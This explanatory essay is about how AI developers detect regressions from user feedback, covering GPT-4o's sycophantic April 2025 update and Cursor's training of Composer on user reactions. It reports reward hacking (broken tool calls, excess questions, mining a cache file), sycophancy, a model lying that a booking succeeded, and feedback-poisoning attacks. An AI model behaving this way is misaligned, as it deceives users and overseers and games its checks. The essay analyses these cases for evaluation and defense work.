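SWE-chat contains a clear example of users supervising an agent. Claude Code can draft a plan before it changes any code. The step that ends the planning makes up only 0.1% of agents' tool calls, but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. Users often stop the agent after seeing its plan, before it has done any damage. Some of those plans were presumably bad, but a user who catches a bad plan early gets better results than one who lets the agent carry it out.

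Interruptions can also fall when an agent improves. Among Anthropic staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A rising interruption rate could therefore mean that the agent is doing worse work or that its users are more skilled.

Timing helps to tell these apart. People gain experience over hundreds of sessions, so growing skill cannot explain a jump in interruptions on the day of a release among new and experienced users alike. An analyst should also compare people who use the same approval setting.

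### Does a complaint point to a real fault?

Researchers disagree about how much developers can learn from what users say in conversation. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two public collections of chats, WildChat and LMSYS. They took answers that users had complained about and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write two replacements for each. It wrote one from the original question alone and the other from the question, the old answer and the complaint.

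A second model, trained to score answers, then chose between the two replacements. On the LMSYS chats, it chose the one written using the complaint only 48% of the time when it was given the complaint, and 19% when it was not. When small models were trained on the replacements, using the complaints helped in most cases on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short tasks, but lowered scores on WildBench, whose tasks are longer and harder.

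Praise was even less reliable. Some users praised a model for complying with a harmful request it should have refused, so a fault that weakened refusals could increase praise.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that the feedback was useful and the scoring was at fault. They took a strong model's answers to 500 hard questions and had another model plant an error in each answer, in four different ways. For example, a command to delete a database's inactive users might become a command to delete all its users. A large and a small model then tried to improve the flawed answers, with and without a simulated user's complaint.

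The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 real complaints. They first had a model remove complaints that would not apply to everyone who asked the same question, such as an objection that a pasta recipe should have been vegan when the user had not asked for that. 48% of the complaints passed this filter.

Decisive cases in the table are those where only the answer written with feedback fixed the problem. The last column shows how often a model judge preferred that answer.

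| Test | Problems fixed without feedback | Problems fixed with feedback | Judge right in decisive cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, large model | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted errors, small model | 49.2% | 80.8% | 80.9% |
| Real complaints, large model | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaints, small model | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The judge tended to reward stylistic changes over substantive corrections. It also did worse on errors that a strong model could not fix without help, which makes sense, because a model that cannot find an error will also struggle to notice that someone has corrected it. Even a bare statement that the answer was wrong raised the share of planted errors fixed by about three percentage points for the large model and ten for the small one.

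The results for planted errors are convincing because the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer. The results for real complaints are much less certain because a model judged whether each new answer had fixed the problem by checking whether it addressed the complaint. This favors answers written with the complaint in view, even when the user was mistaken.

People who checked a sample of these decisions agreed with them well for planted errors (kappa 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but much less for real complaints (kappa 0.24). Some cases may therefore have been wrongly labelled decisive, and the judge may have been right more often than 34% or 54% of the time.

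The dispute matters for regressions because many laboratory evaluations use a model as the judge. If an update introduces errors that the judge cannot detect, the score will stay the same while users complain. But the developer has to recognize those complaints to learn from them. When Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to search whole conversations for feedback, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. A large rise in complaints would still show if these error rates stayed constant, but the count can also change when users start to word their complaints differently, even if their satisfaction stays the same.

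### Simulated users

If a developer could reproduce pushback in the laboratory, it could test two versions of an agent with the same tasks and users, which would remove the problem of case mix. Sending an old session's messages to a new agent does not achieve this, because the messages respond to what the old agent did. For example, a user who wrote "don't commit that yet" would have no reason to write it to an agent that had not tried to commit anything.

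*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) simulates the user instead. Language models read a recorded session and list what the user wanted, what would satisfy each wish, and what led the user to raise it. After each of the new agent's turns, the simulator uses this list to decide what the user would now ask for or object to, and writes a message in the user's style. In the example above, the simulated user objects only if the new agent also commits too early.

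Kim and colleagues tested the method on 89 sessions. A model judge rated the simulated replies 53.2 out of 100 for similarity to the real ones. When the simulator had to write three replies in a row, the rating fell to 44.9. The best competing simulator scored 51.3 and 40.4 in the same two tests.

They also tested whether the simulator could tell a better agent from a worse one. They told one agent to avoid the actions that the real user had objected to, and another to repeat them. Each replay received a score for the share of the user's goals that the agent met, adjusted for the number of messages the user had to send:

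score = goals met × (real user's messages + 1) / (simulated user's messages + 1).

If the agent meets 80% of the goals but the simulated user sends seven messages where the real one sent five, the score is 80% × 6/8 = 60%. The more careful agent won 66.3% of the comparisons, with ties counted as half a win. With the three competing simulators, it won between 51% and 56% of comparisons, which could be chance.

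These two agents had opposite instructions, and an ordinary regression would usually be subtler. Suppose the better version would win only 55% of the time. Detecting that with 80% power would take about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 780

tasks, if each task produces one win or loss. That is almost nine times as many sessions as Kim and colleagues used.

In about half of the replays, the simulated users also pushed back by asking for extra work that the real user had never wanted, such as another round of checks. A comparison may still be fair if they do this equally often with both versions, but the number of objections is not a realistic estimate of how often people would push back. In a separate study, 16 programmers read simulations of themselves and marked 49% of the messages as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them.

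Kim and colleagues used the method to rank five models on 58 tasks. Their ranking had an agreement of 0.80 with Agent Arena, which ranks models by how real users' sessions go. The best of the other published rankings they compared had an agreement of 0.60. Five models make only ten pairs to order, so the difference between 0.80 and 0.60 is one pair.

A developer could use such replays to check whether a new version repeats mistakes that users have already objected to. Replays are much less likely to expose a new kind of mistake, because the simulated user ignores anything the recorded session gives no evidence about. For example, if a new version fills the code with pointless comments and the original agent never did, the simulated user will not object.

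## The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which users rated well

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulses. The update had done well on tests of intelligence and safety, so the regression was in alignment rather than ability. Users in a small A/B test had also liked it. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release.

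### From the A/B test to the rollback

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) uses interviews with current and former employees to describe the decision. Engineers built many candidates for the April update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, users preferred the answers of a candidate that staff called HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

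The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and thought it felt off. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team found it too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user, and employees opened a discussion channel about sycophancy. OpenAI gives a milder account, in which some testers felt the behavior was "slightly" off but the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. None of OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. The company gave its good metrics more weight than a few people's impressions.

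OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. It watched early usage and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt as a stopgap. On Monday, April 28, it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The version OpenAI restored, a late-March update called GG, was also too flattering. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

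### How ratings entered the training

In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal and other changes, including some to memory, had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been restraining flattery.

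A simple example shows how that can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer at 0.80 and a flattering one at 0.60, while the thumbs signal scores them at 0.55 and 0.80. If the thumbs signal makes up 25% of the total reward, the frank answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.65. If a second change adds another signal with the same scores as the thumbs signal and the same 25% weight, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.675. A developer who tested the two changes separately would have approved both, because the frank answer scores higher under either one alone.

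Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more firmly that OpenAI had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. But OpenAI's account includes no results from retraining the model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and the earlier version, GG, was already too flattering before the April changes.

Ratings may also contribute less to sycophancy than people assume. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each training stage of three small open models. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. This is good evidence that sycophancy has other sources, but it does not rule out OpenAI's explanation of why one version of GPT-4o was more sycophantic than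 the version before it.

### Approval, satisfaction and interests

Field data can measure whether a user likes an answer now. It can also measure later satisfaction if developers ask the user again after a month, for example, or check whether the user keeps coming back. It is much worse at measuring whether the answer left the user better off.

After the April update, one user mockingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea "has potential". Suppose 100 people ask about such a café in earnest, and that eight out of ten who open one lose their savings. With invented but plausible numbers, the results might look like this:

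| Of 100 people | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Approve of the answer that day | 55 | 80 |
| Are still satisfied a month later | 60 | 75 |
| Open the café | 40 | 90 |
| Lose their savings | 32 | 72 |

OpenAI would see the data in the first row and could collect the data in the second. The losses happen outside the product, perhaps a year later, and the owners may blame them on the location.

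OpenAI said in its first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when users grow tired of flattery, but not when they go on believing it.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found both kinds of harm in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, though confirmed cases were very rare. Some people sent personal messages that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed, for example by ending relationships, and most of them still believed the theories. A satisfaction survey could detect the regretted messages, but people who still hold a false belief would probably rate Claude well.

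Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users had chosen to rate. Those with a moderate or severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs, values or actions received thumbs-up ratings more often than average.

### How people rate flattering answers

The strongest experimental evidence comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed people's actions 49% more often. In one case described by The Decoder, someone asked whether it was all right to leave trash hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors should take their trash home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

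Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that was randomly assigned to either affirm or disapprove of what they had done. On seven-point scales, those it affirmed felt about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated the answers as better and trusted the model more, and their stated likelihood of using it again was 13% higher.

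These results fit the April incident well, but the experiments had no neutral version, so part of the gap may come from people disliking disapproval rather than liking praise. Also, people who say they would use a model again may not actually do so.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, included a model's ordinary behavior in their comparison. They gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions and had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one of the resulting versions. In a separate test, a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer.

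| Version | Correct answers after pressure |
|---|---|
| Frank | 81.9% |
| Default | 59.6% |
| Mildly flattering | 44.7% |
| Strongly flattering | 8.7% |

People rated their satisfaction with the frank version at 3.76 out of five on average, compared with 4.41 for the default. Neither flattering version differed significantly from the default on satisfaction, respect or trust. A company that replaced the default with the strongly flattering version might therefore have seen little change in its ratings, even though the model had lost most of its resistance to pressure. But with about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a difference of a few tenths of a point. The instructions also changed how warm the model was, not just how much it agreed, so people may have disliked the frank version's manner more than its opinions.

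More flattery can even lower users' approval. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,510 people make ten decisions each, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Before each decision, participants talked to an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one or none. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and weaker evidence suggested they were less keen to use it again.

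Flattery did not always make decisions worse, either. About 62% of the considerations that the ordinary chatbot raised supported what the user was already inclined to do. But after using it, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had not used a chatbot, and did slightly better on tasks with a right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and allow for it. Users may find this easier when deciding on an investment than when dealing with a quarrel.

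Together, the experiments suggest that approval rises as a model goes from frank to agreeable, then levels off or falls. If so, ratings would fall after an update that made a typical model franker, and might barely change after one that made it more flattering. HH beat less flattering versions in its A/B test, but it also differed from them in other ways that users may have liked.

People also struggle to notice how flattery affects their own thinking. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to discover the rule behind sequences of numbers. Of those shown random examples that fit the rule, 29.5% found it, nearly five times the share among those who used default GPT. Sycophantic help also made participants more confident in their guesses.

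*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) describes a participant who had a mistaken theory about a technical problem. A chatbot with low sycophancy disagreed, and the participant rated it as unreliable because they still believed the theory. Another participant did worse with a highly sycophantic chatbot but blamed their own questions. A product's records would show a poor rating for the better chatbot and no complaint about the worse one.

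### What Bing's bug can and cannot teach

At Bing, as Kohavi and colleagues found, a bug that made results worse raised both searches and revenue. The rise in searches becomes easier to interpret if an analyst splits up the total:

searches per user = visits per user × searches per visit.

Suppose people normally visit ten times a month and search twice per visit, for a total of 20 searches. If a bug lowers visits to 9.8 but forces people to make 2.25 searches per visit, the total rises to about 22. The higher total suggests that people like the product more, but the drop in visits suggests that they like it less.

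The number of messages per user is just as ambiguous for a chatbot. A longer conversation can mean that the model is helping, that its first answer failed, or that it keeps the conversation going for its own sake, as OpenAI's testers thought HH did.

Measuring visits works less well for detecting flattery than for detecting failed searches. People who cannot find a restaurant's opening hours know the search has failed and may eventually try another search engine, but those told that their business plan is brilliant have no such reason to leave. Daily return, the closest equivalent to the measure Kohavi and colleagues recommended, favored HH.

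Longer experiments can still expose some of these errors. The blogger glinden (2012) recalls that pop-up ads won A/B tests at Amazon and stayed up for months, until the company could show that they hurt customers' happiness and long-term revenue. The customers' annoyance eventually affected their behavior, but a flattered user may never become annoyed.

### The complaints that exposed it

Real use exposed the April regression within days. OpenAI says it monitored "early usage and internal signals, including user feedback", but doesn't say which of them changed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT's most vocal users complained immediately about unearned praise. Neither account mentions a fall in thumbs-up ratings or in how many users returned daily, so the complaints were probably the decisive signal.

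Users complained loudly about the model even though it had won an A/B test, possibly because of the difference in scale. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. If one in 100,000 complained publicly, there would be 5,000 complaints, but a test with 100,000 users would produce only one. The complaints also included examples that anyone could judge, such as the soggy cereal café, so OpenAI did not need to know what share of users agreed. Ratings may also have missed the problem because each covers a single answer, while praise becomes tiresome through repetition.

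In March, before HH, Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into them. These emails were some of the earliest warnings, but a system that sorted messages into praise and complaints would have filed them as praise.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries later found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases can't be attributed to the April update, which was live for only a few days, and they don't prove that ChatGPT caused the crises. But even severe harm to so few people would not show up in an average over hundreds of millions of users.

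The complaints also revealed the sudden change in sycophancy more clearly than its underlying level. They led OpenAI to remove HH but not GG. Not everyone objected to flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that about 9% of the discussions it analyzed expressed serious concern about ChatGPT's sycophancy, while some users valued the support and compared it to therapy.

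### A test for flattery on live traffic

OpenAI could have had a model grade a sample of answers from each side of the A/B test for flattery. Suppose 9% of conversations with the old version were sycophantic, and the update raised this to 12%. Detecting the rise with 80% power would take

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.09 × 0.91 + 0.12 × 0.88) / 0.03² ≈ 1,600

conversations per version. If the grader missed a fifth of the sycophantic conversations and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, it would take about 3,500. Even a small A/B test of ChatGPT should provide that many in a short time. The result would have given the testers' impression a number to set against the good ratings.

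OpenAI ran this kind of test a few months later. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the main GPT-5 chat model scored 0.052 for sycophancy on a fixed set of messages, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests on real traffic, the share of sycophantic answers fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5, so part of the improvement on the fixed set could come from the model learning to score well with the grader.

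A laboratory test might have been enough to stop HH, since its flattery was obvious. But live traffic includes subjects and situations that the designers of a fixed test might leave out, such as long conversations and the memories ChatGPT keeps about a user. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made the flattery worse.

Rates of sycophancy can vary widely by subject. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a classifier to grade about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their lives. It found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude and 9% when they did not. A test made up of single questions about careers and money would have missed most of this variation.

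The overall rate also depends on the mix of topics. Relationships were the topic of 12% of these conversations, and if that share doubled, the rate would rise from 9% to about 11%.

A cheaper method would be to ask a few users directly whether the model agrees with them too readily. In an experiment in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people scored highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations above less sycophantic ones. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a random score for a highly sycophantic chatbot would be higher than a random score for a less sycophantic one about 95% of the time. Those chatbots were designed to differ greatly, and users would find a small change between versions harder to notice.

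Users disagree about how much warmth is right, and no grader can determine the right amount. After OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users complained that the new model was colder and that they had lost a friend. Without a separate measure of flattery, those complaints could have looked like evidence of a regression. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

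## Cursor's Composer, trained on the signals that measure it

OpenAI used thumbs ratings as one reward among several when it trained the April 2025 version of GPT-4o. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, relies far more heavily on such signals to train its own coding model, Composer. It turns users' reactions into rewards, trains on them and can release a new version every five hours. Cursor then uses similar signals to judge whether the new version is better. This weakens them as a check, because training can improve a signal without making the model more useful.

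### From a reaction to a new version

Like GPT-4o, Composer learns from rewards, a method called reinforcement learning. Companies usually train coding models this way on simulated tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor also trains Composer on real use, because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

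Suppose a programmer asks Composer to add a date filter to a sales report. Composer edits two files. The programmer keeps one edit, undoes the other and writes "the totals are wrong now". The training cycle then works roughly like this:

1. The editor records these reactions and those of many other users. One cycle collects billions of tokens.
2. A program converts the reactions into rewards. The surviving edit might earn a positive reward, and the undone edit and the complaint negative ones.
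3. Cursor adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded behavior more likely.
4. Cursor runs laboratory evaluations on the new version, including its own benchmark, CursorBench.
5. If the evaluations show no significant regression, Cursor releases the new version and starts again.

The cycle has to be fast because reactions to a version are most useful for training that same version. According to Jackson and colleagues, training on an older version's data would be more likely to push a behavior past the point where it helps.

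In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, 2.28% more of the agent's edits stayed in users' projects, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and waiting times fell by 10.3%. Cursor does not give the number of users, the margins of error, the starting rates, or how long an edit had to stay in a project to count. It also doesn't say whether the changes are relative or in percentage points.

If users normally send a dissatisfied follow-up in 10% of sessions, a relative fall of 3.13% lowers the rate to 9.69%. Detecting this with the usual 80% power takes about 142,000 independent sessions per version. Cursor probably has that many, so the bigger doubt is whether the figures reflect better code. Faster replies alone may have put users in a better mood, and the SWE-chat data suggest that code sometimes survives because nobody has looked at it closely. If surviving edits and follow-ups were also among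 the rewards, as seems likely, the test shows that training improved the metrics it was optimizing, but it is weaker evidence that the code improved.

Frequent releases can also hide a slow decline. With a release every five hours, Cursor could put out about 34 versions a week. Suppose each version's success rate is 0.1 percentage points lower than the last. Detecting one such drop from 70% would take more than three million tasks per version, but after a week the model would be 3.4 points worse. To catch this, a developer has to compare new versions with one from weeks ago, and perhaps keep a few users on that older version.

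### A reward for staying silent

Cursor had earlier used this method for Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

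0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Training therefore favors suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the model had as many chances to make suggestions as before, users accepted almost the same number, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 of 79, leaving about 49 bad suggestions to ignore instead of 70.

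A reward of zero makes sense when Tab shows no suggestion, because the programmer can just keep typing. But a user asks an agent to do a job, and if doing nothing earns a higher reward than failing, training will encourage the agent to do nothing.

### Two ways for Composer to avoid a bad score

Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing what the developer wanted. Jackson and colleagues describe two examples from Composer.

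Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because Cursor did not penalize it for code it hadn't written.

The table uses invented rewards to show why both worked.

| Composer's action | Reward | Expected reward with an 80% chance of success | Expected reward with a 20% chance of success |
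|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts the task | +1 for success, −1 for failure | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Makes a broken tool call, old rule | None (example discarded) | 0 | 0 |
| Makes a broken tool call, new rule | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Asks a question | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An honest attempt gets the highest reward on the easy task, but on the hard one a broken call or a question scores better than an attempt. A discarded example cannot directly make broken calls more likely. However, training keeps penalizing honest attempts at hard tasks, which makes them rarer, so other responses must become more common. Cursor fixed the problem with broken calls by counting them as failures.

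Questions are harder, because Composer should ask when a request is ambiguous. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less and less and changed the reward, but did not say how. One option would be to subtract 0.2 from the reward for each question. Composer would then do better to edit whenever its chance of success exceeded 40%, down from 50% in the table. Too large a penalty would make it guess when it should ask. Laboratory evaluations can help find the balance. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one test of how the model handles ambiguous requests and another of whether it edits code when the user only asked a question.

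The excess questions could even have improved the A/B figures. Suppose Composer makes one edit per task, and users keep 90% of its edits on 60 easy tasks and 40% on 40 hard ones, or 70 of 100 edits. If Composer asks questions instead of editing on all the hard tasks, users keep 54 of 60 edits. The share of edits kept rises from 70% to 90%, but users keep 16 fewer edits.

### Do real users expose cheating?

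Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder for a model to get away with in real use. In a simulator, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but real users "trying to get things done are less forgiving", so each attempt to cheat works like a bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. That is true, but such a reward is hard to find.

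Their argument holds when users notice a defect quickly and react in a way that lowers the reward. Suppose Composer deletes a failing test and leaves the bug in place. A simulator that only checks whether the remaining tests pass would reward this, but a programmer who runs the program would see the same bug and complain within minutes. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the Qwen team, also calls users the most faithful judges of a coding agent. Training on user feedback improved the team's results on five internal benchmarks, by 13.3 percentage points on one.

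Cursor's own cases fit the argument less well. Broken tool calls presumably annoyed users, but Cursor was discarding the examples that contained them. It found the excess questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and it does not mention complaints.

Developers can also catch cheating in simulations. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks in which the model had to rebuild features removed from a program. In one case, it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. AI monitoring tools detected this without involving users. The Qwen team combined a filter for badly designed tasks with monitoring of the agent's actions. The share of benchmark tasks that its agent solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share solved honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

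Users are much less help when they cannot see the defect. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models on rewards that imitated human approval, then asked people to judge the answers. Ten students judged the programming answers, with up to ten minutes per program and the option to run their own tests. They approved 14.3 percentage points more of the programs written after training than of those written before, although barely more were correct. They approved wrong programs 18.3 points more often. The trained model wrote programs that were harder to read and had fewer of the errors people usually look for. Some wrong programs passed every test the students wrote.

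Cursor's users can spend longer than the ten minutes Wen and colleagues' evaluators had, and they have more reason to get the code right. But many users now accept an agent's work without reading it, so the evaluators may have been more careful than the average user.

An agent can also hide a failure. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the model badly when it admitted the error, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded. A real traveler might not find out until they reached the airport, long after giving the rating.

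In another setting, only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful encouragement, such as support for taking drugs. The model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and behaved normally with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not change. The harmful replies went only to users who were satisfied with them, so no one was likely to complain. Language models played the users in these experiments, so the results show that this kind of training can produce such behavior, but not how often it does so in real products.

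Some harm appears too late to be detected in a training cycle of a few hours. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar ones that did not. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain disappeared after two months. Automatic warnings about code quality rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and both increases lasted. The projects had adopted Cursor by March 2025, a year before Cursor described its training on Composer users, so that training did not cause these increases. But Composer's users usually respond within an hour of an edit, which is too soon to know whether the code will be hard to maintain.

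### Users who poison the feedback

A rival or a prankster can also exploit a system that learns from users. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether someone with an ordinary account could plant false information or unwanted behavior in a model using only prompts and ratings. They mixed poisoned ratings with ordinary feedback and trained small open models on the mixture.

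In a multiple-choice test, the model chose a false piece of financial news 34% of the time before training on 100 poisoned ratings and 10,000 ordinary ones, and 73% of the time afterward. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned ratings, not their share of the total. In a separate experiment using 200 poisoned ratings out of 2,000, the model wrote code with a particular security weakness in 60% of its answers to open-ended programming tasks. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

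The attack was much weaker when the model had to state a new falsehood in its own words. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were poisoned, the false claim appeared in only 16% of answers. Hillel and colleagues did not test commercial systems, which may filter their feedback.

A laboratory evaluation before release may not stop such an attack. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), poisoning 10% of the training comparisons made two models more likely to express an opinion the attacker had chosen, but both still improved on the benchmark.

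A rival can poison a company's metrics more easily when the company has few users. Suppose users are dissatisfied in 3% of 100,000 daily sessions, and a rival adds 1,000 that all end in a complaint. The rate rises to 4%, which looks like a serious regression. With ten million daily sessions, the same attack would raise it by only 0.01 percentage points. A large company's averages are therefore hard to manipulate, but if Hillel and colleagues' result holds for larger models, its model may not be much harder to poison through training than a small company's.

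### Developers who choose the score

Developers also have a commercial interest in the numbers. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains how Meta picked a signal for its chatbot. Meta chose the heart emoji, which users added to about 0.1% of messages, because its meaning was clear, it was available in large numbers, and people who gave hearts were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later. These criteria are reasonable, but the company also wants to keep users whether or not the chatbot is good for them.

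Meta trained three versions of the model, with zero, moderate and high weight on hearts, and tested each on at least a million prompts in an A/B test. Hearts rose by 9.7% with the moderate weight and by 28% with the high one. But both versions scored worse on helpfulness and safety in laboratory evaluations than the version with zero weight, and helpfulness fell further with the high weight. Training too hard for hearts also produced a model that kept ending its replies with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" If a company published only the 28% increase, the result would look like a clear success.

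The smaller gain is also less certain. If users gave hearts to 0.1% of a million messages, the first version received about 1,000 and the moderate one about 1,097. The standard error of the difference is √(1,000 + 1,097), or about 46, so a gain of 97 is only just significant. The gain of 280 for the high weight is almost six standard errors. (More prompts would make both results stronger, and several hearts from the same user would make them weaker.)

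A developer can also measure many things and report only the best results. With 20 independent metrics tested at the 5% level, luck alone has a 64% chance of making at least one difference significant. Choosing the metrics before the test and publishing all of them prevents this.

Discouraging complaints is easier still. If a company moves its feedback button into a submenu and half as many people find it, complaints fall by half even though the product hasn't changed. A company that rewards staff for low complaint rates gives them a reason to hide the button. Outsiders can allow for such changes only if the company reports when it changed the button and how many people saw it.

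### Defenses and what they cost

One defense is to keep some signals out of training. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe Keep Rate, the share of the agent's code that remains in a project after fixed periods. Cursor uses it to judge changes to its harness. The company could train Composer only on reactions from the first hour and use the one-month Keep Rate as a check. If the early reactions improved while the one-month rate fell, Composer might be learning to please users with code they would later replace.

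Withholding a signal from training leaves the model with less information to learn from. The withheld signal also stops being independent if the developer uses it too often to choose releases. Suppose a developer tests 34 equally good versions on 500 tasks each, with a standard error of 2 points, and releases the one with the highest score. On average, that score will be about 4 points too high, even though no version trained on the tasks.

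Developers can also delay rewards until the consequences are known. *RLHS* (2025) argues that people give better feedback after seeing an outcome than when predicting it, and shows in theory that using this later feedback generally reduces the gap between the model's behavior and the user's interests. But if Cursor waited 30 days for each reward and still released a version every five hours, the feedback would arrive 144 versions late. Delayed outcomes are therefore easier to use for checking Composer than for training it.

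A company could try to predict the outcome earlier. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, trained a model to judge coding sessions from 24 features of the agent's and user's behavior and the few real outcomes available. On tasks where the choice mattered, picking the attempt this model rated highest out of eight raised the success rate by 15.9 percentage points over picking at random. But the prediction is still a proxy, and an agent trained on it may learn to produce sessions that only look successful.

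Random audits can find defects that users miss. If 2% of sessions contain a hidden defect, experts who check 150 random sessions have a 95% chance of finding at least one, if they recognize every defect they see. If they recognize only half, they need to check about 300. For a defect in one session out of 1,000, even auditors who miss nothing need to check about 3,000. At an hour per session, that is more than a year's work for one person, and the auditors have to read users' private code.

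An AI judge is cheaper, but using its verdicts in training can make the problem harder to detect. When Williams and colleagues removed conversations that a judge considered harmful from the training data, the booking model stopped claiming false successes but began to talk users out of booking, which the judge was less likely to catch. An auditor whose verdicts never enter the training data does not give the model an incentive to evade detection.

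Finally, a company can limit how much each account influences training. If each account is capped at two ratings per training round, an attacker who needs 100 poisoned ratings in a round needs 50 accounts. This deters a lone prankster more than an organized group. Stricter identity checks could help against groups, but honest users would lose some privacy. A cap also reduces the influence of the people who use the product most, who may be the first to notice a subtle fault. The company can still accept unlimited bug reports from them, since engineers can check those before acting on them.

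## OpenAI's replay of past conversations through unreleased models

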